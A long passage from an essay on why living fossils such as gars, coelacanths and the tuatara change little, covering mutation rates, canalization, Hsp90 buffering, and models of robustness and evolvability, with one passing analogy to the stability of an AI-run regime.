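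Bergeron and colleagues found that species with larger long-term populations tended to have lower mutation rates. This fits the drift barrier hypothesis, in which selection improves copying accuracy until the next improvement is too small to overcome chance. Chance is stronger in small populations, so they should stop at a higher error rate. Casane and Laurenti used this argument against the idea that coelacanths copy their DNA unusually accurately, since the largest known population, in the Comoros, has only 300 to 400 adults. But they also assumed that coelacanth generations are not extremely long, and later work on coelacanth scales contradicts that assumption.

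The best way to settle the matter for gars would be to count new mutations in gar families. Bush and Goriely (2023) point out in *Fine-tuning germline mutation rates across evolution* that such counts measure mutation in a single generation, whereas comparisons between species measure substitutions over much longer periods and depend on fossils or other evidence for their dates.

### Hybrids after 105 million years

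The alligator gar and the longnose gar belong to the two living genera of gars, which separated about 105 million years ago, but they still interbreed in the wild in Texas and Oklahoma. Brownstein and colleagues confirmed this from DNA and found that the hybrids' skulls were intermediate in shape between the parents'. Previously, the most distantly related parents known to hybridize in nature were ferns from two genera that separated about 58 million years ago.

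The researchers also identified a fish that seemed to have one hybrid parent and one alligator gar parent, which would mean that at least some hybrids are fertile. This evidence is thin because it comes from one fish and one of the classification methods did not firmly assign any fish to that category. The broader pattern fits the snowball model. In vertebrate groups whose exons evolve faster, the oldest pairs of species that can still hybridise split more recently. But the comparison covers only a few groups, and they differ in many other ways.

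The next link, from compatible genes to few species, is weaker. The two genera have lived alongside each other in North America for more than 55 million years without merging. Brownstein and colleagues found no evidence of ancient gene flow between them. *Stable genome structures*, which used 69 fish and far more DNA, found some, but the three species it examined were still clearly distinct. Brownstein and colleagues think that differences in behaviour and life history keep the genera apart. If so, species can stay separate without incompatible genes, and a slow build-up of incompatibility need not keep the number of species low. A group may also have few living species because many died out. And a lineage does not need to have few species to keep its form, as quillworts and tadpole shrimps show.

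Slow mutation could also preserve a body form more directly, by limiting the variation available to selection. But the limit would have to be extreme to preserve it for 100 million years. If gars had only a hundredth of the median heritable variation, a trait under very strong selection would double in about 30,000 generations rather than 300, which is about 300,000 years at ten years per generation. Slow mutation might do more to prevent new structures, which may depend on rare mutations, than to prevent changes in size and proportion.

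### Stable chromosomes and an awkward coelacanth

*Stable genome structures* shows that ghow gars' chromosomes are arranged, like the single letters of their DNA, has changed slowly. The researchers assembled new genomes for the alligator gar and the longnose gar. The alligator gar's genome was up to 83.35 per cent identical to the reconstructed genome of the common ancestor of the longnose and spotted gars. Gars had undergone about 0.5 rearrangements within chromosomes per million years, fewer than any other vertebrates in the comparison.

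The study suggests that low activity among transposable elements may be part of the reason. These sequences can copy themselves or move around the genome, sometimes disrupting genes or rearranging chromosomes. The alligator gar had the lowest rate of recent insertions among the vertebrates examined, though the researchers warn that their method may miss elements found only in certain lineages.

The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that gars have the slowest rates of both structural and sequence evolution of all vertebrates. The paper's own results do not support the claim about sequence evolution. In a tree built from about 43 million positions across whole genomes, the coelacanth has the shortest branch, meaning the fewest substitutions, and the discussion section acknowledges that the coelacanth evolves more slowly than gars. Another test, on single-copy genes, found that gars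 evolved at about the same rate as most of the other supposed living fossils.

This also conflicts with Brownstein and colleagues' 2024 finding that coelacanths have rates of genetic change similar to those of most other vertebrates. Some of the disagreement may come from which DNA each team could compare. Whole-genome comparisons between distant relatives can use only sequences that are still similar enough to match up, which may favour slowly changing ones.

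### Coelacanth and tuatara genes

The rate of change in coelacanth DNA was in dispute well before these studies. Casane and Laurenti reviewed twelve informative studies published since 2010 and found that only four had concluded that the coelacanth genome evolves slowly. All four had started from the assumption that the fish is a living fossil. Casane and Laurenti also objected to one common argument, which infers a low mutation rate from the small genetic differences among living coelacanths. For neutral sites, the expected diversity within a population is

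π = 4N_e μ

where N_e is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population in which chance would have the same effect. A small population can therefore have little diversity even if its mutation rate is ordinary.

Cavin and Alvarez report that most genetic studies this century have found slower change per year in coelacanths than in other vertebrates, at least in mitochondrial DNA and protein-coding genes. (Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, have their own small set of DNA.) The size of the difference is less certain. *Whole Genome Sequencing of the Asian Arowana* found that coelacanth proteins changed more slowly than those of land vertebrates but at more than half their rate, considerably faster than an earlier study had found.

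Comparing the two living coelacanth species does not settle the question either. According to *Analysis of the transcriptome of the Indonesian coelacanth Latimeria menadoensis*, large stretches of their genomes are 98.7 per cent identical, but estimates of when the species separated range from 6 to 40 million years ago. The 1.3 per cent difference means that each lineage changed by about 0.11 per cent per million years if the split was 6 million years ago, but by only about 0.016 per cent if it was 40 million years ago.

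The tuatara's reported rates conflict partly because they were measured in different kinds of DNA. The very fast rate reported in 2008 came from a region of mitochondrial DNA, while the slow rate from the 2020 genome came from fourfold degenerate sites in DNA from the cell nucleus. Gemmell, Rutherford and colleagues (2020), in *The tuatara genome reveals ancient features of amniote evolution*, describe the tuatara's overall rate of molecular evolution as moderate. The nuclear rate matters more here because one region of mitochondrial DNA is a poor guide to the thousands of nuclear genes that help build the body.

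Transposable elements have been more active in the tuatara and coelacanths than in gars. Gemmell and colleagues found thousands of identical copies of these elements in the tuatara, a sign that they moved recently or are still moving. Coelacanths have active elements too. In the sterlet, a small sturgeon, Du and colleagues found recently active elements, along with proteins that change even more slowly than a gar's. The sterlet's ancestors also duplicated their entire genome about 180 million years ago, and the fish still has both copies of about 70 per cent of its genes. Yet sturgeons have changed very little in form since the Triassic. Low transposable element activity may help keep gar chromosomes stable, but other living fossils have kept their form without it.

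### Whether genes and bodies change together

If slow genetic change causes slow change in form, lineages with faster genetic change should tend to change form faster. Tests of this prediction have had mixed results. Asar, Sauquet and Ho (2023), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Methods for Detecting Correlated Rates*, describe an analysis of 13 vertebrate data sets that found no link between the two rates and an earlier study that found a link in seven of eight data sets.

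Asar and colleagues examined how reliable such tests are by simulating data in which the two rates either rose and fell together or varied independently, then applying five statistical methods. The best method estimated both rates on each branch of the tree and checked whether they were correlated. It detected a real link in about 86 per cent of cases and reported a false one in 1 to 3 per cent. Another method, which tested whether a single set of branch lengths fitted both kinds of data, detected every real link but reported a false one in roughly half the cases where none existed.

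They then compared 410 nuclear genes with 30 features of flowers in 111 species of flowering plants. The best method found no significant correlation. Two of the five methods did find one, but one of these was the method prone to false positives, and missing data may have skewed the other's result. With only 30 features, the analysis could have missed a weak correlation. Even a clear correlation would not show that slow genetic change keeps bodies from changing, because something else, such as a small population, could speed up change in both.

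Individual lineages are stronger evidence against a simple link between slow genetic change and unchanging bodies. Cartilaginous fishes, the group that includes sharks, have slowly changing proteins but varied bodies. *The whale shark genome reveals patterns of vertebrate gene family evolution* found slow genetic change even in the largest living fish, so a low rate of change did not prevent the evolution of great size.

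Sendell-Price, Tulenko and colleagues (2023), in *Low mutation rate in epaulette sharks*, measured mutation directly in a small reef-dwelling shark. They compared two parents with nine offspring and estimated 0.7 mutations per billion sites per generation, about a seventeenth of the human rate. The estimate is based on only five mutations, one of them unconfirmed, and has a plausible range of 0.14 to 1.41. Sharks range from bottom-dwellers to top predators. *The western painted turtle genome* describes another slowly evolving lineage, with extreme physiological adaptations.

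Slow genetic change is therefore not sufficient for an unchanging form, and it does not seem to be necessary either. The tuatara, for example, has a moderate rate of genetic change. *Stable genome structures* also counts lancelets, small fish-like relatives of the vertebrates, as living fossils, yet *Decelerated genome evolution in modern vertebrates* found that their proteins have evolved at least as fast as those of land vertebrates. The tuatara is the better example because the fossil evidence for little change is less direct in lancelets than in gars, though the tuatara's skeleton did keep changing, at a slower rate.

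Gars may still owe part of their stability to a low mutation rate. But even gars accumulate mutations, and over 100 million years some must have affected genes that build the body. The body form could have survived only if development absorbed the effects of these mutations or selection removed them. In an AI-run regime, the equivalent of a low mutation rate would be digital error correction, and the biological evidence gives no reason to think that accurate copying alone would keep the regime's behaviour the same.

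## Canalization: how development absorbs mutations and disturbances

Development can keep many mutations from showing in the body. In 1942 the British biologist Conrad Waddington proposed that natural selection adjusts development to "bring about one definite end-result regardless of minor variations in conditions" (quoted in *Canalization of Gene Expression in the Drosophila Blastoderm*). He called this canalization. He had noticed that an embryo's cells form distinct tissues rather than a continuous blend, and that wild animals of one species look much alike although their genes differ, while mutants vary more.

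*Mechanisms of gap gene expression canalization in the Drosophila blastoderm* describes how Waddington pictured development as a ball rolling down a slope with several valleys. A small disturbance, such as a mutation or a cold spell, pushes the ball a little way up the side of its valley, and it rolls back. A large one can push it over a ridge into the next valley, and the animal then develops differently.

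### Waddington's heat-shocked flies

If development absorbs small genetic differences, animals that look alike should carry many hidden ones. Waddington (1953), in *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, looked for them in a stock of wild fruit flies from Edinburgh. Under normal conditions, every fly he examined had a complete posterior crossvein, a short vein that joins two of the wing's long veins. When he heated roughly 20-hour-old pupae to 40 °C for four hours, 34 per cent of the adults had an incomplete or missing crossvein.

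Waddington then bred two lines and heated the pupae of both in each generation. In one line he bred only from flies with broken crossveins, and in the other only from flies with complete ones.

| Generation | Broken crossveins after heating, line bred for breaks | Broken crossveins after heating, line bred for complete veins |
|---|---|---|
| Original stock | 34% | 34% |
| 5 | 62% | 34% |
| 10 | 71% | 24% |
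| 16 | 85% | 7% |
| 23 | 97% | 14% |

He also let some pupae from the first line develop without heating. For 13 generations all of these flies had complete crossveins. In generation 14 a few did not, and by generation 16 this had risen to 1 to 2 per cent. Waddington bred from these flies and obtained four lines in which 67 to 95 per cent had broken crossveins at 25 °C without heat shock. He used the term genetic assimilation for this process, in which a trait that at first needed an outside trigger comes to develop without it.

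The genetic variants behind the assimilated trait were much more likely to have been in the original stock already than to have been produced by the heat. Crosses showed that the trait depended on several genes, and Waddington argued that so many suitable mutations could hardly have arisen and spread in so few generations. *Conrad Waddington and the origin of epigenetics* quotes his later remark that the experiment failed in inbred lines, whose members have few genetic differences for selection to use. In a similar experiment, described in *Inheritance of Acquired Traits in Insects and Other Animals*, ether vapour made some flies' balancing organs grow into something like a second pair of wings, and after fewer than 30 generations of selection untreated flies developed them too.

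A simple model accounts for the crossvein figures. In this model, many genes and chance add up to a score for each fly, the scores follow a bell curve, and the crossvein breaks when the score passes a threshold. Heating lowers the threshold. In generation 16, 85 per cent of heated flies passed the lower threshold and 1 to 2 per cent of unheated flies passed the higher one, which puts the two thresholds 3.1 to 3.4 standard deviations apart. In the original stock, 34 per cent of heated flies passed the lower threshold, so only about one unheated fly in 4,000 to 13,000 would have passed the higher one. This estimate is rough, partly because Waddington heated the pupae within a narrower range of ages from generation five onward, but it explains why he saw no broken veins in unheated flies at first. Heating let him pick out flies with high scores, and breeding from them shifted the curve until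 some flies passed the higher threshold without heating.

Waddington thought that selection had also canalized the new form, in effect cutting a new valley that led to a broken vein. The threshold model doesn't require this change, and his data fit both explanations. His experiment is therefore strong evidence that a uniform population can hide a lot of genetic variation, but much weaker evidence that selection had changed how well development was buffered.

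### Redundancy, feedback and chaperones

Part of the buffering comes from redundancy. When one gene fails, another may do its job. De Visser, Hermisson and colleagues cite work on yeast in which up to half of the mutations that disable a gene hardly affected growth and survival, because other genes compensated. That result holds for laboratory conditions, and some of the disabled genes may well matter elsewhere.

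Gene networks can also correct errors through feedback. In the early fly embryo, genes called gap genes mark out broad regions of the body. Each gap gene makes a protein that helps switch other gap genes on or off, and many gap genes shut each other down. If one embryo starts with slightly more of an early chemical signal than another, this mutual control removes part of the difference, and the regions end up in nearly the same places in both.

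Chaperones are proteins that help other proteins fold into working shapes. One of them, Hsp90, interacts directly or indirectly with about a tenth of a cell's proteins, according to *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal* (Sayed, Şahin and colleagues, 2025). Many of these proteins control development. A mutation that makes such a protein slightly unstable may have no visible effect as long as Hsp90 keeps it in shape. Heat and other stresses damage many proteins at once, and a cell may then need more Hsp90 than it has, as the 2012 commentary *Hsp90 depletion goes wild* explains. Without enough Hsp90, the unstable protein fails and the mutation's effect becomes visible.

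Hsp90 is probably not unique in this respect. *Evolutionary capacitance as a general feature of complex gene networks* (Bergman and Siegal, 2003) reports that disabling almost any gene in simulated networks could expose hidden variation. *Network Hubs Buffer Environmental Variation in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* (Levy and Siegal, 2008) reports that about 5 per cent of yeast genes, when deleted, made the cells' form more variable. Those genes tended to interact with many others. The two proportions are not directly comparable, because the yeast study measured buffering against environmental differences and the simulations measured buffering against genetic ones. Both studies suggest that robustness comes largely from how gene networks are connected, rather than from any single protein.

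### Hsp90 in fruit flies

In 1998 Suzannah Rutherford and Susan Lindquist reported experiments on flies with too little working Hsp90. As *Hsp90 Inhibitors and the Reduction of Anti-Cancer Drug Resistance* recounts, the flies had one faulty copy of the gene for Hsp90, and a small share of them had deformities in one part of the body or another. A drug that blocks Hsp90 had similar effects. When Rutherford and Lindquist bred from flies with a particular deformity, nearly all the descendants had it after several generations, even when the researchers restored normal Hsp90.

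The deformities also differed from strain to strain, which suggests that each strain already carried its own hidden variants. If a shortage of Hsp90 simply damaged development, different strains should have had much the same deformities. Rutherford and Lindquist called Hsp90 a capacitor, after the electrical component that stores charge and later releases it.

Biologists call the stored differences cryptic variation, and a little arithmetic shows why they build up. Suppose that mutation turns normal copies of a gene into harmful ones at a rate u per generation, and that each harmful copy reduces its carrier's number of offspring by a fraction s. In a large population the harmful version settles at a frequency where new copies replace those that selection removes:

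q ≈ u / s

If buffering hides a fraction b of the harm, selection acts only on what is left, and the frequency rises to

q ≈ u / [(1 − b)s]

Buffering that hides 99 per cent of a variant's harm lets the variant become 100 times as common. When stress disables the buffer, all the copies take full effect at once.

The same equations show that buffering does not reduce the harm from this gene in the long run. At equilibrium, the average harm is the frequency of the bad copies multiplied by the visible harm of each, which equals u with or without the buffer. A new buffer reduces the harm at first, but variants accumulate until the population loses as many offspring to them as before. Selection then removes harmful copies as fast as mutation supplies them, just as in an unbuffered population.

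### Small eyes in cavefish

The Mexican fish *Astyanax mexicanus* gave researchers a better test of evolution in nature than laboratory fly deformities did, because it has river populations with eyes and cave populations without. In *Cryptic Variation in Morphological Evolution* (2013), Rohner, Jarosz and colleagues raised young fish in a drug that blocks Hsp90. The standard deviation of eye size among river fish rose by 83 per cent, with some treated fish having larger eyes than any untreated fish and others having smaller eyes than any untreated fish. The drug had no such effect on an inbred strain of zebrafish, so it was apparently exposing genetic differences among the river fish and not merely deforming eyes.

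The researchers next crossed treated fish whose eyes were smaller than those of any untreated fish. After this single round of selection, many of the offspring had smaller eyes than any untreated river fish, even though they were raised without the drug.

Cavefish have lost their visible eyes but keep the eye socket, so the team measured sockets instead. In fish from one cave, the drug made the sockets smaller on average but did not make their size more variable. This would be expected if selection in the cave had already removed the variants that enlarge eyes and kept those that shrink them.

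An ordinary feature of caves can release the same kind of variation as the drug. Rohner and colleagues found that cave water contains fewer dissolved salts than river water and so conducts electricity much less well, with readings as low as 230 microsiemens against about 1,300. River fish that grew up in water like this switched on their stress-response genes, and the spread of their eye sizes rose by 50 per cent. This makes a role for Hsp90 in the loss of eyes plausible, though nobody can check what happened to the first fish in the caves. Hsp90 can't explain all of cave adaptation, since blocking it released no hidden variation in body size or in the number of sense organs that detect water movement.

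### Objections to the capacitor idea

Most of the variation Hsp90 hides may be useless. Sayed and colleagues, who favour the capacitor idea, accept that the vast majority of traits revealed by blocking Hsp90 in animals are harmful. In the cavefish experiment, most of the other abnormalities either killed the fish or disappeared as the fish grew.

But the traits released this way are not always harmful. Carey, Gorman and Rutherford (2006), in *Modularity and Intrinsic Evolvability of Hsp90-Buffered Change*, compared six fly lines in which the frequency of a deformed-eye trait differed by up to 120-fold. They found no measurable differences in survival, lifespan or competitive success. Sayed and colleagues reduced Hsp90 in some flour beetles, and a small-eyed form appeared among the descendants and persisted for generations without further treatment. Under constant light, small-eyed pairs produced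 an average of 24.3 offspring, compared with 18.3 for their normal-eyed siblings. Under a normal cycle of light and dark, there was no significant difference. This shows that reducing Hsp90 can release a trait that is useful in one unusual setting, but it is little evidence of how often that happens.

Another objection is that stress might create variation instead of revealing it. A shortage of Hsp90 may make transposable elements jump, and each jump can cause a new mutation. According to Genes to Genomes, a genetics blog, Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues repeated Waddington's experiments, and in their version new mutations could also drive the effect.

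In *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations* (2025), Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues looked for such mutations in flies they had selected for extra wing veins. Heated and unheated lines had similar numbers of new insertions. No new insertion had reached a frequency above 50 per cent in the assimilated lines, and the few above 10 per cent were not near genes whose activity had changed. One transposable element did matter, but it was already present in the ancestral flies and became more common under selection. New insertions are also unlikely to explain the beetles' small eyes, since two different treatments produced them through the same region of DNA, and random jumps are unlikely to hit the same place repeatedly. New mutations may contribute in some experiments, but they are not needed to explain the main effect.

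Sabarís and colleagues also obtained extra veins by selection without heating the flies. Some of the variants evidently had visible effects in at least a few flies under normal conditions. Stress can reveal hidden variation faster, but is not always necessary.

The fly and fish experiments show that Hsp90 conceals some existing variation, but they do not show that it protects development against mutations in general. In natural populations, selection tends to preserve mutations that Hsp90 hides and remove those that it fails to hide or makes worse. Blocking Hsp90 in such a population will therefore reveal many hidden variants even if Hsp90 hides only a small share of new mutations. To test for general protection, researchers would need to study new mutations before selection has acted on them.

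### Reliable development and ease of change

Buffering might also make a population slower to adapt, because mutations that change nothing visible give selection nothing to act on. Ikeda, Kaneko and Hatakeyama (2026), in *Global geometry of the genotype—phenotype map*, studied this in a model small enough for them to examine every possible genotype. The phenotype S is a set of six units, each either +1 or −1. The genotype J sets, for each of the 15 pairs of units, whether the two tend to match or to differ. Each phenotype has an energy,

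E(S; J) = −(1/√6) Σ J_ij S_i S_j

where the sum runs over all pairs, and a genotype produces a phenotype with a probability proportional to e^(−E/T). Phenotypes that fit more of the pairwise settings have lower energy and appear more often. T is the amount of noise in development. Penetrance is the probability that a genotype produces a given phenotype, here the one it produces most often. A genotype's fitness is the probability that three of its units match a target pattern set by the environment, or the exact reverse of that pattern.

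The genotypes that suit one target form a connected region, in which neighbours differ by one mutation. Genotypes in the middle of the region had high penetrance and tolerated mutations well, while those near the edge developed less reliably but were fewer mutations away from genotypes that suit a different target. When Ikeda and colleagues simulated evolution, selection favoured the middle if the target was fixed and noise was strong, and the edge if they switched the target often. A larger model with 20 units gave the same result, and genotypes that had evolved under strong noise took longer to adapt to a new target.

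With little noise, genotypes in the middle and at the edge of a neutral network were about equally fit, so the population could drift freely between them. The disadvantage of reliability therefore depends on how noisy development is and how often the environment changes. A lineage in a steady habitat could become more reliable and slower to change, which sounds a lot like a living fossil.

However, the model leaves out cryptic variation. It follows one genotype at a time and tests one mutation at a time, whereas the flies and cavefish responded quickly because their populations already held many hidden variants. Reliable development may make it harder for fresh mutations to produce a new form, but still let a population respond quickly when the buffer fails.

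### From generations to geological time

Canalization explains why a species looks the same from one generation to the next despite genetic differences and varying weather, but on its own it poorly explains why a form lasts 100 million years. Waddington's flies reliably developed a complete crossvein, yet within a few dozen generations he had bred a line in which most flies lacked one. Gars have had millions of generations, and if selection had steadily favoured a different shape for even a tiny fraction of them, canalization would probably not have prevented the change.

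The genes that buffer development mutate like any others, and once a buffer weakens, only selection against the resulting misshapen animals can restore it. Over long periods, canalization therefore depends on stabilizing selection, which removes departures from the usual form.

The buffering experiments described here used flies, beetles, cavefish, zebrafish and yeast, so they do not show whether coelacanths, gars or tadpole shrimps are unusually canalized. A uniform appearance would not show this either, because animals with few genetic differences would also look uniform. Researchers could block Hsp90 in gar embryos and compare them with other fish, but if little variation appeared, it could mean either that gars are well buffered or that their low mutation rate has left them with little variation to hide.

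## When robustness helps or hinders the capacity to evolve

Robustness can slow evolution, because when development absorbs most mutations, selection has few differences to act on. But robustness by itself doesn't explain living fossils. Waddington's flies and the Mexican cavefish also developed reliably, and both changed within a few generations once stress exposed their cryptic variation. Robustness can also help a population change without any buffer failing, because a mutation with no effect today can change the effect of a later one.

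### A map with eight genotypes

A genotype-phenotype map lists the phenotype that each genotype produces. For example, an imaginary flower's colour might depend on three DNA sites, each with two possible letters, written 0 and 1. This gives eight genotypes. Each has three neighbours, the genotypes that differ from it at one site.

| Genotype | Colour | Neighbours | Share of neighbours with the same colour | Other colours one mutation away |
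|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | white | 001 white, 010 white, 100 white | 3/3 | none |
| 001 | white | 000 white, 011 red, 101 blue | 1/3 | red, blue |
| 010 | white | 000 white, 011 red, 110 yellow | 1/3 | red, yellow |
| 100 | white | 000 white, 101 blue, 110 yellow | 1/3 | blue, yellow |
| 011 | red | 111 red, 001 white, 010 white | 1/3 | white |
| 111 | red | 011 red, 101 blue, 110 yellow | 1/3 | blue, yellow |
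| 101 | blue | 111 red, 001 white, 100 white | 0/3 | white, red |
| 110 | yellow | 111 red, 010 white, 100 white | 0/3 | white, red |

The four white genotypes form a neutral network, a set of genotypes that share one phenotype and are linked by single mutations. A lineage can mutate from 001 through 000 to 100 and stay white at every step.

The robustness of a genotype is the share of its neighbours with the same phenotype, so 000 has a robustness of 1 and 001 has a robustness of 1/3. The robustness of a phenotype is the average over all its genotypes. For white, this is

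(1 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3) / 4 = 1/2

Evolvability here means the number of other phenotypes one mutation away. This is narrower than the usual sense because it ignores whether the new phenotypes are useful. It is 0 for genotype 000 and 2 for genotype 001. The evolvability of a whole phenotype is the number of other phenotypes one mutation away from any of its genotypes. Each white genotype can reach at most two other colours, but together they can reach all three, so white has an evolvability of 3. Blue has only one genotype, with a robustness of 0 and an evolvability of 2.

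In this map, the most robust genotype is the least evolvable, yet white is both more robust and more evolvable than blue.

### Wagner's folded RNA

RNA offers a real map from genotype to phenotype that a computer can explore. An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of unit, and it folds as some of the units pair with each other. The sequence of units is the genotype and the pattern of pairs is the phenotype. According to *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts*, the 17 million possible sequences of 12 units produce 57 structures. Among sequences of 20 units, 95 per cent produce only a tenth of the structures. The genotypes for one structure do not always form a single network. In *Topological Structure of the Space of Phenotypes*, Aguirre, Buldú and colleagues (2011) found that the 12-unit sequences fall into 645 separate networks.

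Wagner (2008), in *Robustness and evolvability*, used sequences of 30 units, each with 90 neighbours. He first took one sequence for each of 75,000 structures and found that the more robust a sequence was, the fewer new structures appeared among its neighbours (rank correlation −0.64). He then sampled 100 sequences for each of 25,000 common structures and found the opposite relationship for whole structures, with more robust structures tending to be more evolvable (correlation +0.55).

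The reversal happens because neutral networks differ far more in size than in robustness. In Wagner's sample, the number of sequences per structure varied about 1,600-fold, but robustness only 37-fold. Two sequences with the same structure also tend to have different new structures next to them. A larger network therefore has slightly fewer new structures around each sequence but many more around the network as a whole. *A tractable genotype–phenotype map modelling the self-assembly of protein quaternary structure* compares this to surface area, because a network that spreads further through genotype space has more surface and so touches more phenotypes.

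The +0.55 correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. Wagner could not examine every sequence in such large networks, so he multiplied the number of new structures in his sample by how common the original structure was. Common structures tend to be robust, so this multiplication would produce some positive correlation by itself.

Wagner's simulations of evolving populations avoid this problem. Each started with 500 copies of one sequence, and each copy mutated once per generation. Wagner discarded mutants that folded differently and replaced them with copies of the survivors. After ten generations, populations with a common, robust structure were one mutation away from an average of 2,118 new structures, compared with 874 for populations with a rare, fragile one. Fewer mutations were fatal in the robust populations, so more variants accumulated. When Wagner repeated the test with 4,000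 structures, the effect was in the same direction but modest, with a correlation of 0.27.

Wagner let sequences wander towards distant, randomly chosen structures, and the robustness of the starting point made almost no difference to the number of steps they took. The typical walk passed through 63 structures, so the properties of the first one soon stopped mattering.

### Why moderate robustness is fastest

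Wagner counted the phenotypes within a population's reach. Draghi, Parsons and colleagues (2010), in *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation*, asked how long a population takes to produce the one it needs. Their model has five quantities:

- N is the number of individuals.
- μ is the chance that a newborn carries a new mutation.
- q is the chance that a mutation is neutral, which measures robustness.
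- K is the number of other phenotypes that a single mutation can produce from a given genotype.
- P is the total number of alternative phenotypes.

At first, all P alternative phenotypes are lethal. Then the environment changes and one of them becomes the fittest. Draghi and colleagues call a genotype adaptable if this phenotype is among the K it can reach. Each neutral mutation creates a genotype that can reach a new random set of K phenotypes, so the new genotype has a K/P chance of being adaptable.

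Suppose that N = 10,000, μ = 0.001 and P = 100. If K is also 100, every genotype is adaptable, so neutral mutations do not help and robustness only slows adaptation. The favoured phenotype arises Nμ(1 − q)/P times per generation, so the average wait is 10 generations with no robustness (q = 0) and 100 generations when q = 0.9.

Now let K = 5, so that only one genotype in 20 is adaptable. If q = 0, the population has no neutral variation, and it will wait forever unless its single genotype happens to be adaptable. If q = 1, no mutation ever changes the phenotype, so it will also wait forever. The shortest wait must be somewhere in between, and a rough calculation shows where. New adaptable genotypes arise at a rate of

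NμqK/P = 0.5q per generation

Each begins with one individual, and most soon die out by chance. While the genotype lasts, each birth among its carriers has a probability

r = μ(1 − q)/K = 0.0002(1 − q)

of producing the favoured phenotype. A neutral genotype has a chance of roughly 1/t of lasting t generations, and if it does, it will have had roughly t² births by then. It needs about 1/r births to succeed, which means lasting about 1/√r generations, and the chance of that is about √r. The average wait is therefore about 1/(0.5q√r) generations.

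| Robustness, q | New adaptable genotypes per generation | Chance that each one succeeds | Approximate wait in generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.3% | 1,500 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 1.2% | 560 |
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.8% | 370 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.4% | 500 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.1% | 1,400 |

Greater robustness increases the number of genotypes that can adapt, but makes each of them less likely to undergo the final adaptive mutation. The first effect is larger when robustness (q) is low and the second is larger when it is high, so raising q helps adaptation at first and then hinders it.

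These estimates are for a population that starts with no adaptable individuals. Many populations already have some, which shortens the wait, but Draghi and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations and in a more careful mathematical approximation. The best level of robustness is lower when K is closer to P, because more populations then have adaptable individuals from the start. The pattern also held when neutral mutations replaced only some of the K phenotypes, and when the alternatives were harmful rather than lethal.

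For RNA sequences of 40 units, Draghi and colleagues estimated that K is about 19 and P more than 60,000, so K can be much smaller than P. They also found that larger populations and higher mutation rates bring the result closer to the simple expectation that robustness slows adaptation. Robustness is therefore more likely to speed up adaptation in a small population that mutates slowly. Coelacanths seem to fit that description, but K, P and q are unknown for a coelacanth's skeleton, which could easily be too robust to benefit.

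### Where the positive link fails

*Evolvability and robustness: A paradox restored* (Mayer and Hansen, 2017) is a reply to Wagner's paper, which was subtitled "a paradox resolved". Mayer and Hansen generated many random maps from genotypes to phenotypes, both of which were strings of yes-or-no values. Within a single map, the more robust phenotypes were usually more evolvable, as Wagner had found. This finding looks solid, since Wei and Zhang (2017) proved in *Why Phenotype Robustness Promotes Phenotype Evolvability* that the expected relationship within random maps is positive. But when Mayer and Hansen compared whole maps, those with higher average robustness had lower average evolvability.

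They interpret each map as one character of an organism. Having five petals might then be both more robust and more evolvable than having six. But if petal number is a more robust character than petal length, it should be less evolvable.

Mayer and Hansen also argue that the relationship between robustness and evolvability tends to be negative for ordered phenotypes, such as sizes. This makes sense, because development that dampens mutations makes each one change size less, which produces a narrower range of sizes. They conclude that Wagner's idea relies on strict and somewhat unrealistic biological assumptions. Syrowatka, in *Evolvability and Robustness A Paradox in Evolutionary Theory*, a doctoral thesis that includes their paper, concludes that the relationship depends on the mechanisms that shape the genotype-phenotype map.

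Most questions about living fossils compare one character with another, or the same character in lineages that develop differently. Wagner's positive result does not cover those comparisons, and the old intuition that robust characters change less is probably a better guide to them. That intuition could explain why coelacanths gained hardly any new structures after the Cretaceous while their proportions kept changing, but only if the structures were more robust than the proportions. This is plausible, but we cannot establish it from fossils.

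### Peaks and traps

Having many phenotypes within reach is of little use if they are all less fit than the current one. Biologists picture this as a fitness landscape, in which the height of each genotype is its fitness. Selection moves a population uphill until it reaches a peak, where any nearby change would lower its fitness. A living fossil may have kept its form because it is on such a peak.

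Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, review what is known about how populations cross such landscapes. One recent result connects peaks to evolvability. Suppose that a neutral network has ε other phenotypes next to it and that every phenotype has a random fitness. The network is a peak if its own fitness is the highest of ε + 1 values, so

probability of being a peak = 1/(ε + 1)

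The chance of being a peak is 1/4 for the white flowers and 1/3 for the blue ones. A network with 100 neighbouring phenotypes would be a peak about 1 per cent of the time. Peaks with more neighbours are also higher on average, since they have to exceed more fitness values. A phenotype with high evolvability is therefore less likely to get stuck, and if it does, its fitness is probably high. Fitness isn't really random, though, because similar bodies often work about equally well.

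A population can also get stuck on a large neutral network that isn't a peak, because it drifts among equivalent genotypes and may take a very long time to find one of the few that lead to something better. Researchers call this an entropic trap. In a study of Biomorphs, simple computer-generated shapes, 32 per cent of simulated walks were still going after a million steps, and the other 68 per cent had stopped on a local peak. Such a trap could keep a lineage's form the same for a long time even though a better form exists, especially if the lineage mutates slowly. But Srivastava and colleagues note that populations tend to escape these traps more easily than they escape peaks.

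Landscapes with many peaks seem to leave populations stranded on low ones less often than biologists used to expect. Even in a completely random landscape with four possible letters at each site, about 53 per cent of all genotypes have an uphill path to the average peak, meaning a path on which every step increases fitness. Experiments on a bacterial enzyme and on a protein that regulates genes also found landscapes that had many peaks but were easy to cross. However, a population may not take an uphill path even when one exists.

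The structure of development also affects the capacity to evolve. Chaturvedi (2026), in *Architecture-dependent Effects of Trade-offs on Evolutionary Navigability and Epistasis*, simulated maps in which a genotype passes through several layers of interacting elements before it becomes a phenotype. More than 40 per cent of mutations had no effect by the last layer. Wide maps with few layers could be hard to cross even when they had few peaks, while wide maps with many layers were easy to cross despite a moderate number of peaks. In wide maps with few layers, high fitness was easier to reach when fitness depended on two conflicting traits.

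So the number of peaks is weak evidence of whether a lineage is stuck. Biologists have measured detailed fitness landscapes mostly for single molecules, and a landscape changes when the climate or other species change. It is therefore hard to test whether gars or tadpole shrimps are on a peak or in an entropic trap.

### Proteins that kept an old job

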